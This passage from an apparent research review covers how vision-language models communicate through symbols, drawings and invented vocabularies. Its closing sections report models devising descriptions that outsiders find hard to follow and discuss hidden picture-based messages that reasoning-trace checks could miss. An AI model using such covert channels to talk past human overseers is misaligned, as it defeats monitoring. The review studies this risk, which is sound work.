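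Limited capacity can't explain the failures, because picking one of four options takes 2 bits and a choice among 288 symbols can carry about 8. Two networks trained together would have assigned a symbol to each concept, but these receivers couldn't learn such a code because only the sender kept a record of earlier attempts. A symbol therefore had to suggest the right answer to a receiver seeing it for the first time. Few simple shapes suggest philosophy more than history, whereas a drawing can show a scene.

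In the coding game, the sender using symbols needed an average of 5.2 attempts for Claude, 1.3 for Gemini and 14.0 for GPT-5.4. Free drawing took fewer attempts for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT-5.4.

### Senders choose the obvious symbol

When Claude had to convey recursion, it mostly sent spirals, infinity signs and arrows, although hearts and triangles had influenced it most in the earlier test. The other two models showed a similar mismatch between the symbols they sent and those that influenced them.

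Since the receiver was a copy of the sender, the sender could in principle have found the best symbol by testing each one on itself. Choi and colleagues' speakers and the agents in the Signification Game do something like this when they score their own messages. A vision-language model that has to pick a symbol in a single attempt seems to rely on what people associate with recursion. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that training models to describe images builds associations from pictures to ideas, but puts little pressure on models to make those associations available when they produce a picture.

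Part of the gap may come from prompt order. In the main test, the picture came before the problem. When the researchers put it at the end, spirals and branching arrows, which are much closer to the symbols the models send, had the strongest effect on Claude and GPT-5.4. The associations a model acts on may therefore depend on whether it processes the task before the picture.

### What seven people could read

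Seven people then took the receiver's place, three for the symbols and four for the free drawings. The symbol group first saw some of the symbols that had influenced the models most and chose between recursion and iteration. Their choices matched the effect on the model about 36% of the time (chance 50%), and they mostly took hearts to mean iteration. They identified the intended strategy about 67% of the time when senders had chosen the symbols to convey it, so the senders' intuitions were closer to people's than the receivers' responses were.

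People also judged symbol messages from runs in which the first attempt had failed and a later one had worked:

| Game | Chance | First attempt | Final attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion or iteration | 50% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Concepts | 25% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Stories | 25% | 77.8% | 55.6% |

In all three games, the messages became harder for people to read as the sender adapted them to the receiver. But free drawings stayed readable. People chose the right concept about 79% to 91% of the time and the right story every time. The game did not reward likeness, whereas Mihai and Hare had to add such a reward to make their drawings legible. The receiver had learned to see from human images and did not adapt to the sender, so a drawing that made sense to people was probably also the easiest way to communicate with the receiver.

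The evidence about symbols is weak because only three people judged them. The results for concepts correspond to 17 and 12 right answers out of 30, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The comparison also included only first attempts that the receiver had misread. In almost half of all runs, the first symbol worked and the sender never replaced it, so the comparison reveals little about symbol messages in general. It does show that feedback can make what a picture means to people differ from what it conveys to a model, as Mihai and Hare did deliberately with their dog picture.

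The sender and receiver were also always the same model, so the games did not test whether Claude could draw for Gemini. Free drawings would probably work between different models, since people could read them and the three models often used similar layouts for the same story. Symbols seem less likely to work, because the models responded to them so differently.

### Whether partners adapt to each other

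People who play a drawing game repeatedly come to rely on their shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do the same, using a text game with tangrams, abstract figures that look like puzzle pieces. One player described a figure from among 20 on a board, the other had to identify it, and they swapped roles after each success. The paper compares 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs.

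The agents succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and people in 99.8% (chance is 5%). Over a session, people cut the content words they used per round to about 30% of the starting number. The agents still used about 90% of theirs, although they had access to the whole conversation, including the earlier boards.

Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching one player's descriptions with those of a player from another pair who had described the same figure at about the same stage. People shared expressions far more often with their real partners than with artificial ones. For the agents, 97.9% of turns contained a shared expression in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs. This measure could hardly have detected a private vocabulary among the agents, because their turns were about eight times as long as people's and almost always overlapped somewhere. The lack of shortening in the agents'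 descriptions is stronger evidence that they did not develop one.

People had more chances to shorten their descriptions because they referred to each figure 3.93 times on average, compared with 1.72 times for the agents, whose sessions ended whenever a player gave away the target's label. But people already used shorter descriptions at the second mention, while the agents shortened theirs only slightly.

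The agents also had no incentive to be brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* added one when training Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In simulated games, the training program sampled four descriptions of each target and taught the model to prefer the shortest one that a listener model understood. In games about photographs with human listeners, the trained model shortened its messages by 41% over a game, while success rose by 16%. When the researchers rewarded success alone, messages became 7% longer.

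### Replying with a picture

In the games described so far, the sender learns only whether the receiver understood, but in *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) it sees what the receiver understood. The sender describes a target image in up to 200 tokens (pieces of words), and the receiver, an image generator, draws the description. The sender then compares the drawing with the target and sends corrections until it decides the drawing is close enough or ten turns have passed.

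The senders were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the receivers were Google's Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Each pair played 140 games. The targets included charts, geometry figures, simple shapes and photographs. Nobody picks from a set of candidates, so there is no right answer to count, and the researchers had three language models rate the likeness from 0 to 10. One of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had not played. Its average ratings for charts, function graphs and geometry figures were:

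| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana draws | GPT-Image-1.5 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 |

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that the sender matters most for quality, but these ratings only partly support that. GPT-5.2 did better than Qwen with Google's generator and no better with OpenAI's. A more precise correction helps only if the receiver can carry it out without spoiling the rest of the picture.

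Over successive turns of correction, the pictures from Google's generator improved, while those from GPT-Image-1.5 stayed about the same or got worse on average. When GPT-5.2 was the sender with GPT-Image-1.5, roughly a third of games ended with a worse picture than they began with. Qwen usually stopped after one turn. GPT-5.2's corrections included coordinates and labels, while Qwen's were mostly about colour and shape.

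Limiting GPT-5.2 to ten tokens per turn made the improvement from first to last picture easier to see, but the final pictures were worse than with 200 tokens. A large gain over a conversation can therefore be due simply to a poor first message.

The ratings are uncertain. Three of the researchers rated the pictures from one pair of models and gave lower scores than the language models did. When choosing which picture, the first or the last, was closer to the target, they agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-5.2, the language model that matched them best, agreed with them 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Referential games avoid this problem because the receiver's choice is either right or wrong.

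### Invented words and hidden messages

Pretrained models can also depart from ordinary language when instructed to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Llama 4 Maverick play a text game with ten images, without any additional training. When GPT-4o had to invent a compact vocabulary, its roughly ten-character descriptions of flags succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of similar length and 10% for chance.

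The researchers also asked for descriptions that an outsider would find hard to follow, and the models partly succeeded. Two copies of the same model often understood each other even when each had made up its own vocabulary, and they understood each other much better than two different models did. Shared training can thus take the place of an agreement on vocabulary, as the broken symmetry of Lewis's game suggests.

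Fifteen people read GPT-4o's descriptions of flags without knowing the invented vocabularies. They picked the right flag 85% of the time from plain English, 43% from the compact vocabulary and 31% from the deliberately obscure one. The compact descriptions were one word long, compared with up to five for the others, so some of the drop with the compact vocabulary comes from length. GPT-4o did better than people in all three conditions, including plain English, so its lead doesn't come only from recognising its own habits.

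Tartaglini and colleagues think deliberate secret communication between models through pictures is unlikely for now, because different models share few associations and senders have trouble using even their own. They are still concerned because adapting pictures to a receiver can make them harder for people to read, and a check of reasoning traces could miss a picture's influence. They see accidental influence as the more immediate risk, since an agent that works from screenshots might change its behaviour because of an icon that nobody meant as a message.
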